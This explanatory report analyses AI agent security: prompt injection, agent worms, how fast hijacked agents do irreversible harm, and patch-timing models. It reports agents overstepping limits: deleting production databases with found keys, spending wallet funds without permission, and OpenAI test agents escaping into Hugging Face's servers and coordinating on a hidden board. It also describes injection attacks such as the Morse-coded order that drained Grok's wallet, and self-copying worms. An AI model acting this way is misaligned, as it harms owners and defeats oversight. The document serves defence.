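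Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid the bounty in November. It raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and expanded the security advice in the tool's documentation. GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March 2026. None of the three companies published a security advisory.

The lack of a record matters because a project can stay pinned to an old version of such a tool. Programs that scan for vulnerable software look for CVE numbers, so they would not flag the old version, and the project's owner may never hear of the risk. CyberScoop reports the same problem with Claude Code, where Backslash Security found unannounced fixes in the update logs, including some for prompt injection.

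The companies have some arguments on their side. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only changes from trusted contributors. Under the CVE Program's rules, a well-documented risky setting that the user chose is not a vulnerability. GitHub can change a hosted agent for everyone at once, so customers have less to do. A CVE record normally identifies a safe version, but the companies can't honestly promise that any version will resist every injection.

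The first argument is weak for people who installed Anthropic's tool before the company updated its advice, since they had little reason to reread the documentation. It is also hard to reconcile with a severity rating of 9.4. The second argument does not apply to users who choose their own version and must replace it themselves.

The last argument has more force, but EchoLeak suggests an answer to it. A record can describe a particular attack route, such as an agent's ability to read access keys and post them in a public comment, and name the version that closes it. Users would then know to update, as long as the record doesn't suggest that the model has become immune to planted instructions. They would also know to replace any keys the old version could have exposed.

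## How fast a hijacked agent causes harm that cannot be undone

Replacing a stolen key stops the thief from using it again, but the thief still has any files already copied. The lasting harm from an attack depends on what the agent did before anyone stopped it and how much of that the owner can repair.

An agent's actions can be reversible, compensable or irreversible. The owner can undo a reversible action, such as an edit to a file whose earlier versions the computer keeps. A compensable action cannot be undone, but someone can make up for it, as when a bank returns a mistaken payment. An irreversible action, such as completing a cryptocurrency transfer or causing physical damage, leaves permanent harm.

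The same action can move from one group to another, depending on the arrangements around it.

| What the hijacked invoice agent does | Usual result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a supplier's account number | Reversible, if the program keeps the old number | Without a history of changes, an employee has to ask the supplier again |
| Pays a false invoice | Compensable, if the bank can return the money | A one-day delay on payments makes it reversible, while a quick withdrawal by the criminals makes it irreversible |
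| Deletes the invoice archive | Reversible, with a separate backup | Irreversible if the agent can delete the backup too |
| Emails a bank password to a stranger | Irreversible leak | A new password prevents further misuse |
| Emails customers' records to a stranger | Irreversible leak | Nothing |

### A deletion that became reversible

Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, gave customers who used its website to delete a storage volume 48 hours to change their minds. If a program sent the same command through Railway's programming interface, the deletion took effect immediately (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume this way on 13 April that the deletion was permanent.

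Later that month, a coding agent sent the same command while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The command deleted the live database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway eventually recovered all the data, which early reports had described as lost, because it keeps separate backups for disasters. Railway then applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, so the command can now be reversed.

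That rescue covered only one kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help. Railway replied that the two cases were very different because its safeguards were for the deletion of a whole volume. An owner who hasn't tested a recovery may not know which of an agent's actions can be reversed.

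Attackers also try to make deletions permanent. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, now routinely target backups. In one case described by Help Net Security, they wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. If an agent has permission to delete both the data and the backup, an attacker who hijacks it doesn't need to gain access to the backup separately.

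### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so most of those roughly 8,000 actions were probably harmless. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

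The 73% is an upper limit because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of actions on harder tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

A small risk per action adds up over a long task. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that was (1 − 0.992^100). In practice, irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers takes them all day, while one that edits code may never take any.

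All these figures describe agents doing what their owners want. They understate what a hijacked agent would do, because an attacker chooses its actions. If the invoice agent read 99 emails and then sent the customer list to a stranger, only 1% of its actions would be irreversible, but the theft would be complete. Also, nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where edits are easy to undo.

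The worst action an agent's permissions allow is a better guide to the danger than its usual behaviour. Anthropic's sample included laboratory agents that moved containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. Some of those actions may have been simulated, but an agent with real control of laboratory equipment could injure people, and restoring a backup would not undo that.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

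A person who has to approve each action could stop the irreversible ones. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Nearly all of those requests may have been safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Hyrax, a software site, reports that in a test that included dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 of them, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so an attacker's command that late in a session would have got past them about 19 times in 20. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

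Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. They seem to read a plan much more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. For the invoice agent, a daily list of payments to new accounts would probably get more attention than a separate request to approve each one.

### Accidents that took seconds

PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Several similar accidents have happened, but how long they took is less well documented. In July 2025, an agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, as Fortune (2025) reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In March 2026, according to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake.

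Agents have also moved money by accident. An OpenAI developer's bot misread a transfer request and sent its entire $250,000 holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees to test a trading app. After failing to get free tokens, the model spent some from a funded wallet without permission, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The harm was small because these were test-network tokens with little value.

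*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells protection for company data, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. There is no matching count of tasks that went well, so the figure can't be turned into a rate.

Accidents are good evidence of how fast a hijacked agent can cause harm, though not of how often criminals will hijack agents. The PocketOS agent found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole Railway account. An attacker in control of that agent could have sent the same command in the same nine seconds.

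### Attacks with known times

In early May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Another agent, Bankrbot, operated the wallet and accepted orders from Grok's public posts. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it, and Bankrbot treated the decoded text as an order.

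Bankrbot sent the tokens within seconds, according to the security firm Zealynx. An earlier version of Bankrbot had refused transfers triggered by Grok's replies, but its developers removed that safeguard before launch. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr recovered about 80% of the money and that the rest is in dispute. No bank could reverse the transfer, so the refund depended on the cooperation of whoever held the tokens.

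In other timed attacks, the agents belonged to the attacker. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) summarises one such attack, which David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described on CNN. He said more than 30 types of AI agent got into a company's systems, stole data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. Kennedy named neither the company nor the flaw the agents exploited, so the only evidence is his account as a responder.

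A better-documented attack on 10 May 2026 began with a flaw in the programming notebook Marimo. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes how the attacker's agent took passwords from the server, used them to obtain another key and copied a database, all in under an hour.

| Incident | Who or what caused it | Harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The owner's agent, by accident | Database and backups deleted | 9 seconds |
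| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | An attacker who deceived the agents | Cryptocurrency sent away | Seconds |
| Unnamed company, 2026 | Attackers' own agents | Data stolen and files encrypted | 14 minutes |
| Marimo server, May 2026 | An attacker's own agent | Database copied | Under an hour |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, during a test | Full control of several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |

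The attackers' agents needed minutes or hours because they had to find passwords and work their way to the data, while the agents in the first two incidents already had access to what they needed. The table leaves out attackers' preparation time, and journalists tend to report the fastest cases, so a typical attack is probably slower.

### Twelve days in which someone could have stopped the agents

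OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when they broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There was no human attacker, and the agents were apparently looking for the solutions to the tasks. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. The agents went from one compromised machine to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to an expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

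OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The recorded intrusion began 12 days later. Containment time therefore depends on how people respond to an alert as well as how quickly they get it.

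Criminal groups leave defenders less time than they used to. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or encrypts files. Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so they no longer need to arrange a sale afterwards.

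The 22 seconds do not measure the time to harm. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed before the receiving group began working in the network. Handovers also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Even so, a company can no longer count on a working day to deal with a minor break-in before the dangerous group arrives. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for 14 days.

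### Slammer, the best-measured worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

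The same researchers' *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) puts the initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses, about 4,000 a second, out of some 4.3 billion possible addresses. If 75,000 of those belonged to vulnerable machines, each infected machine found

4,000 × 75,000 / 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.07

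new victims a second. The number of infections then doubles every ln 2 / 0.07, or about ten seconds.

Slammer needed about 16 doublings to go from one infected machine to 75,000, which at 8.5 seconds each would take a little over two minutes. The actual spread took longer because Slammer's own traffic clogged the network and its copies increasingly reached machines that were already infected.

Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so 16 doublings would have taken about ten hours. It would have doubled only once or twice before administrators who reacted within an hour took action. Many sites started blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

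Slammer was also unusually easy to block because it used a network channel that few important services needed. Blocking a worm that travels by email would also stop legitimate messages, such as invoices.

Worms can spread through software packages too. Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their packages. This kind of worm spreads only when someone installs an infected version, so an agent that installs packages without asking would help it spread faster.

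### Agents that infect other agents

A worm that spreads between AI agents can consist entirely of text. If an email gets an agent to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, every recipient's agent may do the same. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier experiment, Morris II, with showing that such self-copying instructions can work. The paper's own attack spread between agents built on different software, in chains of three steps, without any user action.

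An infection can also outlast the conversation that caused it. In the *AgentWorm* (2026) experiments, the infected agent saved the planted instruction in a file that it loaded every time it started, then passed the instruction on in channels it shared with other agents. When an agent had to paraphrase the instruction, exact-match filters could no longer detect it, but it also lost some of its meaning, which limited how far it could spread.

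Whether such a worm grows depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent emails 200 business contacts, 2% of them use the same agent, and half of those agents obey. Each infected agent then causes

200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2

new infections, so the number of newly infected agents doubles with every round of emails. Eight rounds would be enough to reach a few hundred customers, or slightly more if many of the contacts overlap. If the agents check their email every minute, that takes about ten minutes. If they check it once an hour, people have most of a working day to respond.

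If only 10% of the agents obeyed, each infected agent would cause 0.4 new infections and the worm would die out. In most tests, the best current models obey planted instructions less often than that. But copies of the same agent tend to respond alike, so the rate for one well-chosen wording could be far higher. The worm also doesn't have to search billions of random addresses as Slammer did, because it can take its targets from the address book.

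An agent may also be more easily misled by another agent's work than by a direct request. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in which they could take prohibited actions. On normal tasks, the agents took such actions 0% to 5% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work already in progress and told the agents to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful result directly.

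These rates are probably higher than an email worm would achieve, because the agents received the record as their own earlier work rather than as a stranger's message. The experiment also tested only one step of the spread, and Wu and colleagues say they did not produce an outbreak.

The nearest real case is the one at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found one another on the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). It isn't clear that the behaviour spread from agent to agent. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may have found the board independently, or because their tasks gave them the same information.

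Properly separating the agents would have removed one possible route. In a test of one popular tool for running agents, Wu and colleagues passed data between two environments that looked separate but shared a network by default. Turning off the receiving environment's network blocked the transfer.

### When no patch could have helped the first victims

A patch cannot save the first victims of an attack that begins before a fix exists and does its harm before anyone can write and install one. Suppose an AI model wrote a correct patch in ten minutes and the developer of a hosted agent immediately installed it for every customer. The patch would still come too late to stop a transfer that took seconds. It could interrupt a 14-minute attack only if someone noticed the attack within four minutes, and the company in Kennedy's account took hours to notice.

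A patch can protect even the first targets of a very fast attack if they install it in time. Slammer spread faster than anyone could respond, but Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, and machines with the patch were immune. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but a fix released days earlier could have protected them.

After a zero-day attack, a patch still protects everyone the attackers have not reached. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps could not undo the agents' access to private datasets, but they stopped the agents from getting in the same way again. A patch is also needed after a worm, because a cleaned machine that still has the flaw can be reinfected.

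The faster attackers move from one customer to the next, the fewer customers a later patch protects. Suppose the hosted invoice agent has 300 customers and criminals begin exploiting the missing check on 28 September, robbing 20 customers a day. If the developer notices after two days and needs five more to release a fix, 140 customers lose money and the patch protects the other 160. If the criminals instead email all 300 on the first morning, the patch prevents none of the first thefts, although it stops the agents from paying the same criminals again.

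## Calculating when patching is fast enough

How quickly owners install fixes and how soon attacks come are enough to calculate the share of systems that attackers hit before being patched. Extending the calculation to irreversible harm shows when faster patching would help an agent's owner and when it would barely matter.

### Earlier models of exposure

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a computer as hardened when it has every security fix, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised after a successful attack. The paper compares this model with reports of intrusions through three flaws in the late 1990s. In each case a fix had been available for at least a month before the intrusions were reported. Intrusions through phf, a script supplied with popular web server software, continued for more than two and a half years after its flaw was disclosed.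 *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that one formula fitted the running total of incidents for all three flaws, so the timing of attacks was regular enough to model.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, added measured delays. They calculated the exploitable share of systems by multiplying the share without a fix by the share of flaws for which an exploit exists. Assuming that owners patch half of all systems within about 100 days, the exploitable share peaked at 41% on day 55 and was still 8.5% after a year. The model covers only the minority of flaws that become public before a patch exists. Even for those, writing patches faster made little difference, because most of the delay comes from installing them. Faster installation helped more, and a fivefold speedup would cut the peak by about a quarter, according to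 CSET's one-page summary of the same title. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100, because the delay in writing exploits protects more systems than the delay in writing patches endangers.

### The share of systems hit before the fix

Let *t* be the number of days since the fix came out. *S*(*t*) is the share of systems still unpatched at that time, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attack times, meaning how large a share of the attacks comes on each day. An attack succeeds only against an unpatched system, so the share of systems hit before the fix is

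*H* = ∫ *f*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral adds up the successful attacks day by day. If half the attacks come on day 1, when 90% of systems are unpatched, and half on day 20, when 40% still are, then *H* is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%.

The simplest version assumes constant rates. An unpatched system then has the same chance of getting the fix every day, however long it has already waited, and the same holds for attacks. If *F* is the mean time to fix and *A* the mean time to attack, *S*(*t*) is e^(−*t*/*F*), *f*(*t*) is (1/*A*)e^(−*t*/*A*), and the integral becomes

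*H* = *F* / (*F* + *A*).

Help Net Security reports Verizon's median time for a full repair as 43 days, which can serve as *F*. *A* can be five days, the top of the range that Lbath and colleagues found between a flaw's CVE record and its listing by CISA. *H* is then 43/48, or about 90%.

| Mean time to fix | Share hit, if the mean time to attack is 5 days |
|---|---|
| 43 days | 90% |
| 21.5 days | 81% |
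| 10 days | 67% |
| 5 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 17% |
| 12 hours | 9% |

These percentages apply only to flaws that attackers use, and they assume that attackers eventually try every system. Five days is also a pessimistic choice, since attackers would reach most companies after they reach the first victim, if at all.

### Why modest speed-ups buy little

The odds of a system being hit are *F* to *A*. With *F* at 43 days and *A* at five, they are 8.6 to 1. Halving the time to fix halves the odds to 4.3 to 1, but 81% of systems are still hit. The odds are even when *F* equals *A*. To get *H* down to 10%, owners need a mean time to fix of one ninth of *A*, or about 13 hours.

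Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent automatic updates patched half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. If patching happens at a constant rate, those medians correspond to means of 39 and 59 days. If attacks take five days on average, switching from manual to silent updates reduces *H* only from 92% to 89%. If attacks take 80 days, it reduces *H* from 42% to 33%.

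If AI made both sides twice as fast, *F* and *A* would both halve and *H* would stay the same. But more detailed models can give a worse result. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that speeding up attack and defence equally can increase the rate of successful exploits. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that wait in a queue for repair while each one attracts a growing number of attackers. In its example, a flaw is exploited 34 times on average before it is repaired. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, the average becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers.

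That result depends on Cosandal and colleagues doubling the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. The net growth in attackers therefore rose from 0.15 to 0.55 per unit of time, while the defenders' rate of finding flaws only doubled, from 0.25 to 0.50. If every rate in the model doubled, the average would stay at 34. The danger for defenders is that some rates rise more than others, for example when attacks speed up but finding or installing fixes remains slow.

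### What the real survival curve changes

Qualys publishes measured values of *S*(*t*), counted from CISA's listing. In its latest year, 86% of vulnerable instances were open on the day of listing, 68% after a week, 35% after 28 days, 21% after 91 days, 13% after 182 days and 9% after 364 days. The table below joins these points with straight lines and assumes that the share stays at 9% after that. The attack times are also assumed. The last two columns use the simple formula with Qualys' median and mean times to closure.

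| Mean time to attack | Real curve | Formula with the median, 13 days | Formula with the mean, 36.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 74% | 72% | 88% |
| 30 days | 49% | 30% | 55% |
| 100 days | 31% | 12% | 27% |
| 365 days | 17% | 3% | 9% |

Using the median as if it were a mean works well for fast attacks but badly understates the danger from slow ones, because some systems stay unpatched for months. If the rate were constant, a median of 13 days would imply a mean of about 19 days, so a mean of 36.5 days is a sign that the rate is not constant. Even that mean is too low, because it leaves out instances that are still open.

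Patch times show a long tail whenever fast and slow machines are counted together. Suppose half of all machines take a week on average to patch and half take 100 days, each at a constant rate. After 30 days, about 98% of the machines still unpatched are slow ones, so patching seems to have slowed even though no machine's rate has changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of how often agents fail during long tasks.

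The simple formula also assumes that attacks are spread out over time. If a criminal instead attacks every system on day 5, *H* is the share still unpatched that day. With a mean time to fix of 43 days, that is 89%, almost the same as when attacks are spread out. With a mean of one day, it is less than 1%, compared with 17%. Prompt patching is therefore especially valuable against a mass campaign that begins a few days after the fix, as the one against PaperCut did.

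Negative attack times break the formula altogether. Mandiant's average of minus seven days would give an *H* of 43/36, or 119%, which is impossible. It is better to count the systems hit before the fix separately. If that share is *z*, the total is

*H* = *z* + (1 − *z*) × *F* / (*F* + *A*).

If we assume *z* is 20%, a mean time to fix of one day gives an *H* of 33% instead of 17%, and no update schedule can bring *H* below 20%. Qualys' figures for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, show how large *z* can be. Qualys multiplied the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed open, and found that 36% of the average organisation's total exposure came before the flaw was public. Another 19% came in the first 23 days after disclosure, and 44% came later.

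Data on how long users wait for a fix after the first attack is poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws for which the first evidence of a patch came later than the first evidence of an attack, with a median delay of 7.6 days. But most of those attack dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and the patch is often for a product that contains the vulnerable component.

Attackers may also change their timing when defenders change theirs. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers who respond to the defender's rules for choosing what to patch first. An *f*(*t*) measured while most companies patched slowly may therefore be wrong once they patch quickly.

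### From a hit to irreversible harm

A hit need not cause lasting harm if someone stops the agent in time. The expected irreversible loss from one flaw is

*N* × *q* × *H* × P(*D* < *C*) × *L*.

*N* is the number of systems attackers can reach, and *q* is the chance that they exploit the flaw at all. *D* is the time from the start of the attack to the first irreversible act, *C* is the containment time, and P(*D* < *C*) is the chance that the irreversible act comes before containment. *L* is the loss if it does.

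| Term | Effect of a patch | Effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | None | None for a given number of agents |
| *q* | May rise, because the patch reveals the flaw | May rise, because the agent is worth more to attackers |
| *H* | Falls if owners install it quickly | Little |
| P(*D* < *C*) | None | Rises with fewer approvals and longer unattended runs |
| *L* | None | Rises with wider permissions |

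P(*D* < *C*) is the probability that a hijacked agent does something irreversible before anyone stops it. Suppose that at each step there is a 20% chance that the agent does something irreversible and an 80% chance that a supervisor stops it instead. The agent then causes irreversible harm in 20/(20 + 80), or 20%, of attacks. If the owner replaces the supervisor with a monitor that stops the agent at only 5% of steps, the share rises to 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. All three rates are assumed.

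If the owner also widens the agent's permissions so that *L* doubles, the expected loss is eight times as large. To offset this by patching alone, a company with a 43-day mean time to fix would have to reduce it to 15 hours, which would cut *H* from 90% to about 11%.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes estimating such probabilities from records of agents' steps. Researchers have applied similar statistics to tens of thousands of agent runs, but for only one kind of event. Estimating P(*D* < *C*) requires records of runs that include both the harmful act and the intervention that would have prevented it.

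Faster monitoring cannot help when the first harmful act is instantaneous. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats an irreversible act as an event with no duration, so a monitor has nothing to interrupt. The owner has to prevent the agent from taking the action or delay its effect. Assuming containment occurs at a constant rate and takes six hours on average, a 24-hour delay on payments would reduce P(*D* < *C*) to e^(−24/6), or about 2%.

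### Three agents compared

The cases below use assumed inputs except where a source is named. Suppose *q* is 1% for one agent. Qualys counted 0.74% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 as remotely exploitable, used in attacks and having working exploit code, though the share for popular agents could be much higher. Suppose also that attacks take five days on average, P(*D* < *C*) is 50% and *L* is $10,000. The expected loss per flaw is then $50 × *H*. If the owner will accept a loss of up to $10 per flaw, *H* can be at most 20%, and the mean time to fix can be at most a quarter of the mean time to attack, or 30 hours.

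For **a hosted agent fixed in six hours**, *H* is about 5% and the expected loss is $2.40, well within the limit. The agent would still break even if attacks took one day on average. If they took four hours, *H* would be 60% and the loss $30. Losses could also come all at once, because all customers are exposed until the same moment. If 1,000 customers use the agent and criminals attack them all at once, the expected loss of about $2,400 represents a chance of about one in 2,000 of losing $5 million.

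**For a self-hosted agent fixed in 21 days**, *H* is 81% and the expected loss is $40, four times the limit. To break even, the owner could install fixes 17 times as fast, within about 30 hours, or cut P(*D* < *C*) from 50% to about 12%. An owner who waits to be told about a fix may not be able to install it that quickly. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured the time from a patch to GitHub's review of the security warning, which can delay alerts to users. The median was two days for warnings submitted through GitHub and 28 days for those taken from the US National Vulnerability Database. An owner who updated as soon as a two-day alert arrived would still take longer than 30 hours.

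**A prompt injection with no complete fix.** *F* is infinite here, so the chance of success per attempt, *s*, and the number of attempts, *n*, replace *q* and *H*. The expected loss per agent is

[1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*] × P(*D* < *C*) × *L*.

Suppose the agent receives 20 attempts a year. In PromptArmor's test, 2.4% of attacks succeeded against the most resistant model. At that rate, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds, and the expected loss is about $1,900 a year. These estimates are probably too high, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. If the owner accepts an expected loss of $100 a year, the same as from ten ordinary flaws at $10 each, the agent meets that limit when *s* is 0.1% or when P(*D* < *C*) is below 3%.

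Developers can lower *s* without a complete fix if one repair stops many similar attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) divides all possible attacks into a finite number of "patch regions", each of which a single repair can close. Suppose there are 20 regions and each round of testing has at least a 10% chance of finding an attack in any region still open. After 50 rounds, the chance that any region remains open is at most 20 × 0.9^50, or about 10%. This result assumes that the number of regions is finite and that repairs close them. Both assumptions are doubtful for prompt injection, where attacks are easy to reword. Attackers can also move to any region that is still open, so even many repairs may lower *s* only slightly.

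### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Hosted agent | Self-hosted agent | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | $2.40 per flaw | $40 per flaw | $1,900 a year |
| Halve the mean time to fix | −49% | −16% | Does not apply |
| Double the mean time to attack | −49% | −16% | Does not apply |
| Halve the success rate per attempt | Does not apply | Does not apply | −44% |
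| Halve P(*D* < *C*) or *L* | −50% | −50% | −50% |

Faster fixes help the hosted agent most, although it already gets them quickly, because its *H* is almost proportional to *F*. The self-hosted agent's fixes lag so far behind attacks that halving the delay saves only a sixth of the loss. Its owner would save more by halving either the damage a hijacked agent can do or the chance that the damage happens before anyone stops it. This ranking holds whenever the time to fix is much longer than the time to attack, whatever dollar amounts the owner chooses.

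Some inputs are more uncertain than others. For the self-hosted agent, changing the mean time to attack from 80 days to four hours raises the loss from about $10 to $50, while changing *q* from 0.1% to 10% raises it from $4 to $400. *L* could vary even more, from one small invoice to a company's whole bank balance. An owner can limit *L* by capping what the agent may spend, but nobody has measured *q* well for agent software.

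Other models have the same weakness. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses invented data to simulate what happens when AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and warns that its results do not measure real chances of compromise. It suggests that data from even one large organisation would make the model considerably more realistic. For agents, the data would need to include when each copy received a fix, when an attack reached it, and how long the attacker then had before someone stopped the agent.

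## Protection that does not wait for a patch

The owner of the self-hosted invoice agent would gain more from stopping a hijacked agent sooner, or from limiting the damage it can do, than from installing fixes twice as fast. An owner can often do both without the developer's help. Measures that begin only after a warning or an attack depend on someone noticing in time. Others, such as a spending limit, must be in place beforehand, but they also work against undiscovered flaws.

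### Stopping an attack that has begun

Four stopgaps can block an attack or shorten the containment time.

| Stopgap | Who can use it | Speed | What it interrupts | Where it has worked or been tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known attack at the edge of the network | The owner, or a firm that filters its web traffic | Minutes, once someone has written the rule | Genuine requests that resemble the attack | A Cloudflare filter stopped the PaperCut attack on at least one target |
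| Revoke passwords and keys | The owner, or the service that issued them | Minutes | Everything else that uses the same keys | Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials after the July 2026 breach |
| Switch off a tool or connector remotely | The developer of a hosted agent, or the owner of a self-hosted one | Minutes on a central server, longer if each copy must fetch the change | Tasks that need the tool | CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty detection rules after 78 minutes |
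| Suspend the whole system | The owner or the host | Seconds to minutes | All its work | French public administrations took websites offline before the PHP fix |

The speeds are rough estimates, except for CrowdStrike's, and none includes the time people need to notice the attack and decide what to do. The examples all come from ordinary software and services rather than agents.

A network rule works well against a flaw that attackers exploit with a recognisable request, such as the path traversal flaw in cohttp. It is much less useful against an instruction planted in an email, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

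Revoking keys works best when the agent has its own. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a key it found on the user's machine, so revoking only the keys its owner had given it would not have stopped it. The owner also has to remove the attacker before issuing new keys, or the attacker can steal those too.

Suspending an agent can leave a job half done. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts.

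People can take much longer to decide than the stopgap takes to work. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure and worked independently once inside. Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* that the attack was detected after 19 minutes, but the response began after 19 hours and containment took another nine. A faster way of revoking keys would have helped little, because about two thirds of those 28 hours passed before anyone responded.

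Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security firm Symantec, uses this case to argue that organisations should measure their time to mitigate an attack instead of their time to patch. Symantec sells tools for stopping attacks, so it could benefit from this advice. O'Brien also cites the Zero Day Clock, a website that gives an average time from disclosure to attack of one day in 2026 and a forecast of one minute for 2027. Lbath and colleagues found no such fall in CISA's data. But the advice to prepare for a successful exploit does not depend on the forecast, because a zero-day already leaves no time to patch.

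An automatic monitor could suspend the agent without waiting for a person, but it will make mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor whose AI-based detection system was right in 80% of its alerts over 120 days. In another test, AI triage missed at least 40% of the attack alerts in one scenario. In a third test, text planted in a log misled the model. Suspending the invoice agent by mistake would do its owner little harm, since most suppliers can wait a few hours for their money. Mistakenly suspending an agent that handles emergency calls would do far more harm.

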